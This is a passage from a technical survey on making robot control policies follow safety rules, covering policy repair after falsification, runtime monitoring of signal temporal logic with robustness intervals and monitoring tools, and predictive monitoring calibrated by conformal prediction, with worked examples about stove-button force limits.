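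The improvement from 78.3% to 90.0% counts only encounters where the rule applied, and these rose from 21.0% to 37.6% of the total. Over all random encounters, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3% to 3.7%, which is within the variation between training runs. The gain was clearer on scenarios from the falsifier's training pools, where compliance rose from 35.9% to between 71.7% and 73.3%, depending on the search method. But the repaired policies had trained on scenarios of that kind. Müller and colleagues report no new search against the finished policies, so it is unclear how easily a falsifier could still make them fail.

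The retrained ships reach the goal much less often, perhaps partly because they run out of time. The goal is roughly 10 km away and each run lasts 20 minutes. At the top of the preferred speed range, the direct route takes about 17 minutes, which leaves little time for the wider turns these ships make. The goal rate doesn't distinguish ships that would arrive late from ships that would never arrive, a difference that would matter to a shipping company.

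In the racing game, Sanano and colleagues also raised compliance with a speed limit from 30% to 83%. The designers had changed the reward specifically for these rules, and the test used the same track, so the gains are for the kind of violations they trained against. The worst violation of the track rule had a margin of −19 both before and after the reward change, but it occurred in 1 run out of 100 instead of 92.

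The same method had less effect on a small wheeled robot, where compliance with a rule against long, sharp turns rose only from 9% to 36%. On the real robot, both the old and new policies reached the goal. The new policy took a visibly smoother path, though with more turns than in simulation. Sanano and colleagues did not score the real runs against the rules.

### Training on pairs of successes

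Fan and colleagues' method needs no new reward. They ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states on one LIBERO suite. Of the 1,577 successes, 202 were unsafe, nearly always because the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm. They then formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting state, which could not have been distinguished by success labels alone.

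For each pair, training minimises

log(1 + exp(β[(L(safe) − L₀(safe)) − (L(unsafe) − L₀(unsafe))])) + λL(safe)

L is the policy's error in reproducing the actions in a rollout, and L₀ is the original policy's error. The first term falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe rollout and worse at reproducing the unsafe one. With β = 200, if the error on the safe rollout drops by 0.005 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.005, that term falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The last term keeps the policy close to the safe rollout, so it doesn't lower the loss merely by getting worse at reproducing both.

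The repair reduced task success only slightly, but the gain in safety varied between training runs. With three different random seeds, 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% of rollouts were safe. The weakest run had only seven more safe rollouts in 200 than the original policy. Simply imitating safe successes helped less, with 86 to 88% of rollouts safe. The test used new starting states, so the policy had not memorised particular scenes, but the tasks and the main type of violation were the same as in training. Fan and colleagues say that transfer to other violations and task suites remains untested, so the results don't show whether π0.5 would also press a stove button more gently.

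A repair needs a wider test than the scene that prompted it. One less successful version of the repair drew pairs at random, and more than a third came from a single task, picking up a bowl from on top of a small dish. Unsafe successes on that task fell from 15 in 20 rollouts to 6, but on two other tasks they rose from 1 to 5 and from 9 to 11. An engineer who replayed only the original counterexamples might have missed these increases. A fuller check would also repeat the falsifier's search on the new policy with the same budget, then score fresh random rollouts for every rule and for task success.

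## Checking a run while it is still going

A repaired policy may still press too hard in a kitchen that nobody simulated, so engineers also monitor it while it runs. The trace is incomplete until the task ends, and whether the readings so far are enough for a verdict depends on the requirement.

If the contact force must always stay below 280 N for the next 20 seconds, one reading of 300 N refutes the requirement, but a monitor can't confirm it until the 20 seconds are over. If the pot must be on the stove at some point in the next 20 seconds, a monitor can confirm the requirement as soon as that happens but can't refute it until the deadline. Without a deadline, no finite recording can confirm "always" or refute "eventually". If the office robot must keep returning to two offices forever, no finite recording can confirm or refute the requirement, because the robot may later stop visiting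 them or, if it has stopped, start again.

### True, false or not yet known

Monitors for unfinished traces need a third verdict besides true and false. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and unknown otherwise. Once the verdict becomes true or false, it never changes.

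An "unknown" verdict may be temporary or permanent. If a robot must grip a cup until the cup reaches the tray, the verdict is unknown while the robot is still carrying it, but either delivering or dropping the cup will settle the verdict. In the example of the two offices, the verdict stays unknown however long the run continues. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) makes this distinction with a similar "until" example. An unfinished trace is usually called "good" if it already guarantees success, "bad" if it already guarantees failure, and "ugly" if no finite continuation could make it good or bad. A formula that allows an ugly trace is non-monitorable, according to *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024).

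A requirement can be monitorable in this sense even if a monitor can't detect every violation. Suppose the office robot must also never enter the conference room while the room is busy. The combined requirement is monitorable, because the robot could break the conference-room rule at any moment, which would settle the verdict. But if the robot only stops visiting the offices, a monitor can't detect the violation. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) notes that there are also several competing definitions of monitorability. In practice it is simpler to add a deadline. If the robot must visit each office at least once every ten minutes, a monitor can report a missed visit when the ten minutes are up.

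Computing exact three-valued verdicts for LTL is PSPACE-complete, and the known algorithms can take exponential time as formulas grow. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) describes a much faster method that combines the verdicts of a formula's parts, but it doesn't detect when a formula is true on every trace or false on every trace.

### Bounds on the final margin

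Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) apply the same idea to margins in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. Their monitor computes a robustness interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest margin the finished trace could have. At each time step, both ends equal the predicate's value if the reading has arrived; otherwise they are the lowest and highest values the predicate could take. The monitor then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to each end separately, and for "not" it swaps the ends and flips their signs.

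A shortened version of the stove rule requires that at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the force is below 140 N or falls below it within the next 0.2 seconds. The sensor reads from 0 to 500 N, so for a reading that hasn't arrived yet, 140 minus the force lies between −360 and 140. Each of the three times starts a 0.2-second window, whose margin is the largest value of 140 minus the force in that window. The rule's margin is the smallest of the three window margins.

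| Time (s) | Force (N) | Window 0–0.2 s | Window 0.1–0.3 s | Window 0.2–0.4 s | Whole rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90 | 50 to 140 | −360 to 140 | −360 to 140 | −360 to 140 | unknown |
| 0.1 | 150 | 50 to 140 | −10 to 140 | −360 to 140 | −360 to 140 | unknown |
| 0.2 | 170 | 50 | −10 to 140 | −30 to 140 | −30 to 50 | unknown |
| 0.3 | 160 | 50 | −10 | −20 to 140 | −20 to −10 | false |
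| 0.4 | 130 | 50 | −10 | 10 | −10 | false |

At 0.3 seconds the middle window is complete and contains no reading below 140 N. The upper end for the whole rule drops to −10, so the rule has failed, and the last reading only determines by how much. If the reading at 0.3 seconds had been 120 N, both ends would have met at 20, and the monitor could have reported success one reading early.

Deshmukh and colleagues state that these rules give the tightest possible interval, but they don't always. The requirement "the force is below 140 N, or it is at least 140 N" cannot fail, so before a reading arrives, its true margin lies between 0 and 360. The rules give −140 to 360 because they bound each half of the requirement separately. An interval that is too wide can delay a verdict but can't make it wrong.

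Stopping a simulated rollout as soon as the monitor reaches a verdict saves time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a limit on overshoot in a diesel-engine model. The monitor ended 801 of 1,000 runs early and cut the total simulation time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. With another version of the limit, no run ended early, and monitoring added less than 0.2% to the time. They also tested nine requirements on software that grades students' robot controllers. They report negligible overhead there, under 1%, but their figures support this for only seven of the nine requirements. For one of the other two, monitoring took about 25 minutes and early stopping saved about six. Early stopping also loses some information for a falsifier that ranks scenes by margin, because it gets only a range of possible margins for any run it cuts short.

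These intervals stay wide because they allow for any reading the sensor could produce, however unlikely. Forecasting the rest of the trace can narrow them, but the narrower intervals are no longer certain to be correct.

### Waiting until the readings are in

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a monitoring library that avoids unknown verdicts by rewriting future-time formulas in past-time form. The library delays the verdict on each moment by the formula's horizon, so that all the necessary readings have arrived. For example, "if there is a request, a grant follows within 5 seconds" becomes "if there was a request 5 seconds ago, there has been a grant at some point since". The rewritten formula has a definite value at every step once the history is long enough, but that value applies to a past moment and doesn't show whether the robot can still meet a current deadline.

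Postponing everything by the same amount can also delay the report of a violation. If an engineer writes the whole stove rule in future-time form, its horizon is half a second, so the rewritten rule checks whether the force was below 280 N half a second ago. At LIBERO's twenty steps a second, the monitor would report a 300 N spike ten steps late. A robustness interval would turn negative at once. The past-time rule that Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote by hand would also detect the spike at once, because it applies the 280 N limit to the current reading. Monitoring the two limits as separate formulas also removes the delay.

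### What each reading costs

A monitor stores the formula as a tree, with the predicates as leaves and each operator above the parts it combines. A new reading enters at the leaves, and each operator above them updates its stored results. This is much faster than recomputing the whole formula at every reading. For one requirement on the grading software, the tree took 30 seconds in total and recomputing took 1,355 seconds.

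For time windows, the monitor uses the short list described earlier, which drops any reading that can no longer affect the result. On the original stove trace, the monitor needs the lowest force in the last six readings. After 90, 150 and 210 N, the list holds all three. The 190 N reading removes 210, and 160 removes 190. Then 145 removes 160 and 150, which leaves 90 and 145. When 90 drops out of the window, 145 is the lowest, which gives the margin of −5. Each reading joins the list once and leaves at most once, so the average work per reading is constant however wide the window is. A single reading can still take longer if it removes many others.

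The horizon limits how much memory the monitor needs. At twenty steps a second, a ten-minute horizon covers about 12,000 readings. Some formulas without deadlines need very little memory. For "always", the monitor can keep just the lowest margin so far. Deshmukh and colleagues show that "always eventually A", evaluated on the readings so far, reduces to A's latest value. That value is easy to compute, but it doesn't establish whether the robot meets the requirement. If a robot must keep returning to an office, the value shows only whether it is there now.

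Robustness intervals take more computation, because a new reading can change the interval for every moment that does not yet have a verdict. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed their own monitoring library and RTAMT. The table gives the average time per reading on a laptop, in microseconds. A delayed margin is one that the monitor reports only once the horizon has passed.

| Formula | MSTLO, delayed margin | RTAMT, delayed margin | MSTLO, interval |
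|---|---|---|---|
| "Eventually" over 100 readings inside "always" over 1,000 | 0.29 | 4.8 | 469 |
| "Until" over 1,000 readings | 4.4 | 218 | 2,730 |

A robot that takes twenty steps a second has 50,000 microseconds per step, so even the slowest of these would fit. A force controller running 1,000 times a second has only 1,000 microseconds, too few to compute the interval for this "until" formula.

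### Attaching a monitor to a robot

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. RTAMT can run as another of these programs, without changes to the policy. The engineer lists the topic that carries each signal in the formula. RTAMT subscribes to these topics, keeps the latest message from each, computes the margin at a fixed rate and publishes it on its own topic.

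Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on a simulated Toyota service robot, with separate formulas for perception, planning, control and collisions. When they made the planner produce bad routes, its margin turned negative before the robot hit a desk, while the perception and controller margins stayed positive, which pointed to the planner as the cause. The perception formula compared the robot's estimates with the simulator's exact positions, so it would not work on a real robot without another source of accurate positions. A VLA also has no separate planner to monitor.

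The Matlab toolbox Breach can also compute robustness intervals, but Thomsen and colleagues note that it does so from a fixed start time and re-evaluates the whole signal at each step. That suits a simulation of known length better than a robot that runs all day. MSTLO offers delayed margins, intervals and early true-or-false verdicts, but only for formulas with deadlines.

Using Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool SPECOLA with a simulated policy requires adding an import and four calls to the code that runs the policy. The table breaks down the overhead they measured on 36 LIBERO tasks.

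| Part of each control step | Average time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Policy | 15.7 |
| Simulation | 7.2 |
| Reading the simulator's state | 3.3 |
| Evaluating the formulas | 0.49 |
| Other monitoring work | 0.04 |

Monitoring did not change any action or outcome, but it lengthened the control loop by 17.6% on average. About 86% of the added time was spent reading the state, so evaluating formulas faster would barely help. On a real robot, estimating the same quantities from sensors may take much longer.

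### Lost, late and repeated readings

Monitors are usually designed on the assumption that every reading arrives once, in order and on time. Ferguson and colleagues give two examples where this assumption fails. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and lost drone telemetry can cause spurious readings that force engineers to tune monitors by hand. They model four kinds of fault, namely missing, swapped, repeated and altered messages, and study which requirements are immune to each.

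Swapped or repeated readings don't affect the final verdict on the plain rule "always below 280 N", and a lost reading can hide a violation but can't create one. The timed stove rule is more fragile. In the original stove trace, the violation is exactly six high readings in a row. If the monitor counts readings and ignores their timestamps, losing any one of the six hides the violation, and a duplicate could turn five permitted readings into six. With timestamps, only losing the reading at 0.6 seconds would hide the violation.

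A monitor can miss a violation when a sensor stops sending readings. RTAMT's ROS program keeps using the last message it received, so if the force sensor fails after reporting 90 N, the margin for a 140 N limit stays at 50 N however hard the finger presses. MSTLO gives no verdict until every signal in the formula has a new reading. Neither tool raises an alarm, so the engineer should add a separate rule that limits the age of each signal's latest reading.

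A monitor that uses robustness intervals can also treat a lost reading like one that has not arrived yet. If the 160 N reading in the five-sample example is lost, the final interval is −10 to 50, which correctly leaves the verdict undecided. Reusing the previous 170 N reading would give the right verdict here, but it would cause a false alarm if the lost reading had been 120 N.

When a rule relates two signals, a difference between their clocks can make the monitor's verdict wrong. Suppose the force must fall below 140 N within 0.5 seconds of a command to release the button, and the force sensor's clock is 0.2 seconds behind the controller's. A fall that takes 0.6 seconds then appears to take 0.4 and passes. If the clocks never differ by more than 0.2 seconds, a limit of 0.3 seconds in the formula guarantees the real limit of 0.5, but it also rejects some acceptable runs.

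A monitor can also miss readings when the policy produces actions in chunks. If the monitor runs only when the policy produces a new chunk of ten actions, it gets one reading every half second. In LIBERO, contacts above 200 N typically lasted a single control step, so this monitor would miss about nine in ten of them. SPECOLA avoids the problem by taking a reading after every executed action.

### After the first violation

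For a rule such as "always below 280 N", the interval's upper end is the worst margin so far, so it can never rise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 seconds. The car breaks the limit at 20 seconds, and by 30 seconds the upper end has fallen to −5. The car is back under the limit at 35 seconds and breaks it again between 40 and 45, but the upper end stays at −5 throughout. Restarting the monitor after each violation shows the later ones, but it doesn't show whether a violation is getting better or worse.

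An alternative, causation monitoring, checks whether the current reading contributes to a violation. One version gives a yes or no, and another gives a number for how far the reading is from contributing to one. For "always below 280 N", this distance is 280 N minus the current force.

| Force (N) | Worst margin so far | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 300 | −20 | −20 |
| 330 | −50 | −50 |
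| 250 | −50 | 30 |
| 290 | −50 | −10 |

The causation distance shows both the recovery at 250 N and the new violation at 290 N. Zhang and colleagues prove that the lowest causation distance so far always equals the upper end of the ordinary interval, so switching to the causation distance loses no information about violations.

For this simple rule, an engineer could just plot the force. Causation monitoring helps more when a rule includes a delay. In another of their examples, a car that exceeds a speed of 10 must begin to slow down within 5 seconds. The car's speed passes 10 at 20 seconds, but it keeps accelerating until 30 seconds. An ordinary monitor reports a violation from 25 seconds until the end of the run, while the yes-or-no causation monitor stops marking readings once the car begins to slow.

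In tests on four requirements for simulated car systems, the numerical version took 2% to 93% longer than an ordinary interval monitor. Even in the slowest case, it took up only about 8% of the total running time, most of which was simulation.

The stove rule needs this less, because Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote it without an outer "always". Its margin becomes positive again as soon as the force drops below 140 N, so a later violation still shows up.

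## Warning before a violation happens

The monitors in the previous section allow for every reading the sensor could still produce, so they report a violation only when it is certain. By then the finger has already pressed the stove button too hard for half a second. A predictive monitor is designed to warn earlier. It forecasts the rest of the trace, computes the margin of the completed trace and subtracts an allowance for forecast error. It gives the all-clear if the result is positive and raises an alarm otherwise.

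Suppose the finger has been pressing above 140 N, and three readings remain before the half-second limit. A neural network trained on earlier rollouts forecasts 150, 135 and 120 N for those readings. To meet the requirement, at least one of them must be below 140 N. The forecasts are below it by −10, 5 and 20 N, so the forecast margin is the largest of these, 20 N.

The network's forecasts may be wrong, and its training does not limit the error. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error with conformal prediction. This method measures the network's errors on rollouts it has not seen and uses them to calculate a bound for a new run.

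### Setting the allowance

In split conformal prediction, the engineer uses one set of rollouts to train the forecaster and a separate set to calibrate it. For each calibration rollout, the engineer cuts the trace at the point where the monitor would make its check, forecasts the rest, and subtracts the actual margin from the forecast margin. The result is the overestimate, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. With K calibration rollouts and an accepted failure probability δ, the allowance is the pth smallest overestimate, where

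p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 rollouts and δ = 0.1, p is 90. If the 90th smallest overestimate is 12 N, the certified margin in the stove example is 20 − 12 = 8 N, so the monitor gives the all-clear.

The rule works because, if nothing sets the new run apart from the 99 calibration rollouts, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the overestimates are ranked. It exceeds the allowance only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10%. This holds for any forecaster and any distribution of forces. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, also give an upper limit. If ties are impossible, the probability that the bound holds is at most 1/(K + 1) above the target, or one percentage point here, so the rule is only slightly more cautious than the target requires.

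If p is larger than K, there is no finite allowance. This sets a minimum number of calibration rollouts for each confidence level.

| Confidence | Fewest calibration rollouts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

With the minimum number of rollouts, the allowance is the largest overestimate in the set, so one unusual rollout can determine it. At the simulation speed that Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured, 999 full-length rollouts take just under four hours.

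The argument requires the calibration rollouts and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent runs of one policy in scenes drawn from one distribution meet this requirement, but rollouts from a guided search are not exchangeable with ordinary runs. Neither are the rollouts that trained the forecaster, because its errors on them are usually smaller than its errors on new runs. The steps within a rollout are not independent runs, so a 520-step rollout contributes only one overestimate to the ranking.

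### What the 90% refers to

The probability is taken over both the new run and the choice of calibration rollouts. An engineer who calibrates once keeps using the same allowance, which may be too small. With 99 rollouts, about one calibration set in twenty gives an allowance that holds for less than 85% of new runs. Strictly, each new run needs a fresh calibration set, but Lindemann and colleagues consider this unnecessary when the set is large.

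A stricter version of the guarantee holds for the particular calibration set the engineer has. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) obtains it by lowering δ by √(ln(1/γ)/2K), where γ is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set for which the guarantee fails. For 90% confidence and γ = 5%, this takes at least 150 rollouts. With 999 rollouts, the allowance is the 938th smallest overestimate instead of the 900th.

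Even with a perfect calibration set, the 90% guarantee is an average over runs. Suppose one kitchen in ten is dim and the forecaster does badly there. The allowance could hold in 98% of bright kitchens and only 20% of dim ones, and the average would still be about 90%. If the engineer can name the groups in advance, calibrating separately for each one gives each group its own 90% guarantee. The engineer can also train a second model to predict the size of the forecast error and scale the allowance by that prediction. This usually gives difficult runs a larger allowance, but the formal guarantee is still an average.

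The 10% is also a share of all runs, not of the violations. Suppose a repaired policy breaks the stove rule in 2% of runs. A monitor that always gave the all-clear would be wrong in 2% of runs, well within the permitted 10%, and would miss every violation. At 99.9% confidence, wrong all-clears make up at most 0.1% of runs, so the monitor misses at most one violation in twenty on average. The permitted error rate therefore has to be well below the policy's violation rate, which is the main reason to collect 999 rollouts instead of 99.

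Even at 90% confidence, more than 10% of the monitor's all-clears can be wrong. If it gives the all-clear in only 20 out of 100 runs, all ten permitted errors could be among those 20.

An alarm means only that a violation has not been ruled out. With a forecast margin of 10 N and an allowance of 12 N, the monitor raises an alarm even though it forecasts that the run will pass. To establish that a violation is likely, the engineer has to calibrate the opposite error, which is how far forecasts fall below the actual margin. If the forecast margin is −20 N and the allowance for that error is 12 N, the upper bound on the actual margin is −8 N.

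### Calibrating the margin or the readings

Lindemann and colleagues call the method described so far the direct method because it calibrates the error in the margin itself. Their indirect method calibrates the error in each forecast reading, then calculates the lowest margin those errors allow. In the stove example, suppose the calibrated errors for the three readings are 5, 10 and 15 N. The highest forces consistent with them are 155, 145 and 135 N, so the certified margin is 5 N. This is less than the direct method's 8 N, but engineers can now see that the all-clear depends entirely on the third reading. The formula must not contain "not", because negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one. Engineers can always rewrite an STL formula to remove it.

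The indirect method needs all the error bounds to hold at once, so it divides δ by the number of forecast readings. For three readings and 99 rollouts, each bound is the 97th smallest error instead of the 90th. The number of rollouts needed grows quickly with the length of the forecast. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. For 95% confidence overall, the bound at each step must hold with 99.975% confidence, which takes at least 3,999 rollouts. They had 5,680, and by the formula the allowance at each step is still the largest error in the set.

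They also tested the direct method on two neural-network controllers that steer a simulated car round a long bend. One learned by imitation, and the other uses a certificate function learned from demonstrations. Collecting data was slow, so they had only 200 calibration runs for each controller, too few for the indirect method. The lane rule limits the car's distance from the lane's centre to 2.25. The recovery rule says that if the distance reaches 1.25, the car must begin a five-second stretch below 1.25 within five seconds. Each row of the table covers 100 test runs with one check per run, and the target is 95%.

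| System and rule | Runs where the allowance was large enough | Runs with an all-clear and then a violation |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane | 95 | 1 |
| Certificate controller, lane | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 | 1 |
| Certificate controller, recovery | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is within the range that chance would produce in 100 runs. The last column counts errors among all 100 runs, including any without an all-clear, so it isn't the share of all-clears that were wrong. On the F-16, the indirect method also gave no wrong all-clears, but its certified margins were lower.

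Both methods forecast the signals themselves, so the same forecaster works for any requirement on those signals. When the requirement changes, the engineer recomputes the allowance from the stored rollouts without retraining the network.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids dividing δ. The method first takes the largest error at each forecast step in a separate set of rollouts as the reference error for that step. Each calibration rollout then gets a single score, the largest ratio of its error to the reference error at any step. If the reference errors for the three force readings are 5, 10 and 15 N and the calibrated ratio is 0.9, the allowances are 4.5, 9 and 13.5 N, and the certified margin is 6.5 N. Because each rollout has one score, 99 calibration rollouts are again enough for 99% confidence,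 however long the forecast.

### Checking more than once

The guarantees above cover one check per run, at a moment fixed in advance. A monitor on a real robot would repeat the forecast at every step. If the allowance has a 10% chance of being too small at each of 520 checks, the chance that it is too small at least once during the run could be far above 10%. Errors at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so this chance is lower than it would be for 520 independent checks, but the calibration doesn't measure how much lower.

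One remedy is to divide δ among the checks, which takes at least 5,199 calibration rollouts for 90% confidence over the whole run. With the single-score idea, the engineer instead makes all 520 forecasts on each calibration rollout and keeps only the worst overestimate, scaled by the typical error at that point in the run. The allowance then covers every check at once and needs no more rollouts than a single check does. But it will be larger, so the monitor will raise more alarms.

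### When conditions differ from calibration

An engineer may calibrate a monitor in simulation and then run it on a real arm, or calibrate it in one set of kitchens and use the robot in another. The calibration runs and the runs in use are then no longer exchangeable. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep a guarantee by assuming that the distributions of these two sets of runs differ by at most ε. One measure they use is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give the same event. If dim kitchens make up 1% of calibration runs and 6% of runs in use, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.05.

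For this measure, the adjustment amounts to lowering δ by ε:

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

With 99 rollouts and δ = 0.1, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 changes the allowance from the 90th smallest overestimate to the 95th. If ε reaches 0.1, no finite allowance gives 90% confidence, however many rollouts there are. At 99.9% confidence, ε has to be below 0.001, so the confidence needed to catch rare violations is possible only when the distribution shift is very small.

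Small physical changes can use up most of that room. In one test, five simulated drones flew between obstacles, and the monitor had to predict whether one of them would reach its goal without a collision. The drones' reference speed was 6 during calibration and 5.9 in use, a change of less than 2%, yet the estimated ε was 0.172, with δ set at 0.2. With 500 calibration rollouts, adjusting for this shift moves the allowance from the 401st smallest overestimate to the 487th. In 50 repeated experiments, the adjusted bound held at rates centred above the 80% target. The unadjusted bound fell short of the target on a related requirement that also covered communication between the drones.

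The guarantee depends on ε, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues estimated by comparing forecast errors from 800 runs at the old speed and 500 at the new one. They did this only to validate the method, and say that in practice ε is often unknown and serves as a setting for extra caution. An engineer with 500 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly and would not need ε. Without such runs, the engineer has to choose ε by judgement, and the 80% guarantee is conditional on that choice.

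Sometimes ε can be calculated from a known change in the scenes. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues simulated a Franka robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector at limited speed and puts it down at a target. For deployment, they shifted the 20 cm square of possible starting positions by 1 cm along both axes. The two squares overlap by 90.25%, so the distance between the distributions is 0.0975. If the policy and physics stay the same, the distributions of forecast errors can't differ by more than that. The distances estimated from the errors were lower, at 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect ones. This calculation doesn't work for the difference between a simulated button and a real one, because that difference can't be expressed as a shift in starting positions.

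The arm test also excluded runs in which the arm failed to place the box, including failed grasps. The reported coverage therefore doesn't apply to those runs, which a monitor can't identify in advance. An engineer who wants warnings of dropped objects has to keep runs with drops in the calibration set.

Reweighting the calibration runs is another way to handle shift. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use importance-sampling weights, so in the kitchen example each dim run would count about six times as much as a bright one. The exact guarantee requires exact weights, but they estimate theirs from a limited set of runs in the new conditions. They use the method to classify complete traces, so forecasting from partial traces would need its own test.

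A poor forecaster makes the monitor less useful but does not break any of these guarantees. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues compared three types of network on the drones with a target of 70%. The direct method's bound held in 78, 69 and 87 of 100 test runs. The least accurate network produced the 87, as its widely spread errors led to very cautious margins. With the indirect methods, the bound held in all 100 runs for every network.

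The choice between the methods may depend on speed. For the five drones, the direct method took 0.045 seconds per check, not counting the forecast. The indirect method took 3.1 seconds when it bounded the drones' positions, because it had to search for the worst position within each bound. It took 0.09 seconds when it bounded the predicate values instead. At twenty steps a second, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so only the direct method would finish within one step. The stove rule is far simpler than the drones' requirement, so computing its margins would take much less time.

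### Several possible futures

A policy like π0.5, which acts partly at random, may reach around the pot on the left in one run and on the right in the next. A forecaster that outputs the average of the two paths would predict that the arm hits the pot. Conformal prediction would still give a valid allowance, but it would be very large because the forecast is wrong in both cases.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, forecast each kind of future separately. Their method, GenQPM, works as follows:

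1. A diffusion model generates many possible continuations from the current state.
2. A classifier sorts them into modes, such as "left" and "right".
3. For each mode, the monitor computes the margins and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
4. The monitor widens or narrows each range by an amount calibrated on rollouts of that mode.

For step 4, each calibration rollout's score is how far its actual margin falls outside the range, or a negative number if the margin falls inside. If the 90% rule gives a score of 3 N, the monitor extends both ends of the range by 3 N.

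The table compares this with a single range for all modes. The target was 90% in every mode, and the combined width counts overlapping ranges once.

| Scenario | Width of single range | Combined width of ranges by mode | Coverage in each mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
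| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.1 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

Separate ranges help most when some modes are safe and others are not. At the crossroads with a ban on right turns, a single range runs from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, while separate ranges correctly show that only the right turn breaks the rule. They don't help with the distance from the other car, because every mode is safe there.

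Coverage falls below the target for at least one mode in three of the five scenarios, although Cairoli and colleagues say it always meets the target in each mode. The shortfall is only 0.1 points for the signal, but reaches 3.4 points for the distance from the other car and 3.8 for the room with obstacles. Rarer modes also take more rollouts to calibrate. A 90% range needs at least nine rollouts of its mode, and a mode that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 900 rollouts to appear nine times. With too few rollouts of a mode, its range is infinite, as happened for some states in the room with obstacles, where the robot rarely took two of the four routes.

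The monitor also doesn't identify which mode the robot will take. A driver or planner choosing a turn can use the ranges to avoid the unsafe one. For a VLA that makes the choice inside its network, the monitor can only report that some possible futures break the rule. The share of generated continuations in each mode suggests how likely a violation is, but the calibration doesn't cover those shares.

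### When the policy changes or people react

Calibration applies only to the policy that generated the rollouts. After retraining, the robot moves differently, so the old forecast errors no longer represent the new ones. The engineer then has to collect new rollouts and recalibrate, even if the new policy is safer.

People near the robot make the problem harder because they respond to what it does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route with an allowance for where a pedestrian might go. If the car changes its route, the pedestrian walks differently, and the car then needs a different allowance.

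Their method updates the car's plan in small steps. It calibrates the allowance on runs with the current plan, then enlarges it to cover the pedestrian's possible reaction to the next plan. If the largest change in the car's control inputs is d, the pedestrian's position can change by at most βd at any moment, where β measures how strongly the pedestrian reacts. With a calibrated allowance of 0.8 metres, β = 1.5 and d = 0.2, the next plan uses 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 metres. The method then runs the new plan, recalibrates and repeats. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give conditions under which the plans and allowances converge.

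Finding β is difficult because it depends on limits on how fast the pedestrian's behaviour can change with the car's, which an engineer would have to assume or estimate from data. The first plan also needs an allowance already known to be safe. A retrained VLA pressing a button may have no usable β, because a small change in the arm's motion can make the contact force jump.

The monitor's own alarms can have the same effect. If the calibration rollouts ran without interruption, the forecasts predict what happens when nobody intervenes. Once the robot slows down or backs away after an alarm, the run no longer resembles those rollouts, and later forecasts in that run have no guarantee. The engineer can collect new calibration rollouts with the robot responding to alarms, as long as the alarm rule stays fixed. If the new allowance changes the timing of the alarms, the robot's behaviour changes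 again and the new rollouts are out of date.

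## Monitoring from camera images

The formula for the stove rule uses force, and the formulas for the rules about cups, pots and bystander objects use distances and angles. In simulation, a monitor reads these values from the simulator's privileged state. Huang and colleagues, for example, built their 20 rules from 52 true-or-false conditions, which their monitor computes from the simulator's recorded states. A robot in a kitchen has camera images, joint readings and perhaps a force sensor. Software has to estimate the other values, and the monitor can only check the rules against those estimates.

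Some quantities, such as force, barely show in an image. A finger pressing a button at 90 N may look the same as one pressing at 150 N. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) showed 13 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) recordings of robot attempts and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model's balanced accuracy was 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no model scored above 0.60. The stove rule therefore needs a force sensor, and cameras are better suited to rules about where things are.

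### How an error reaches the verdict

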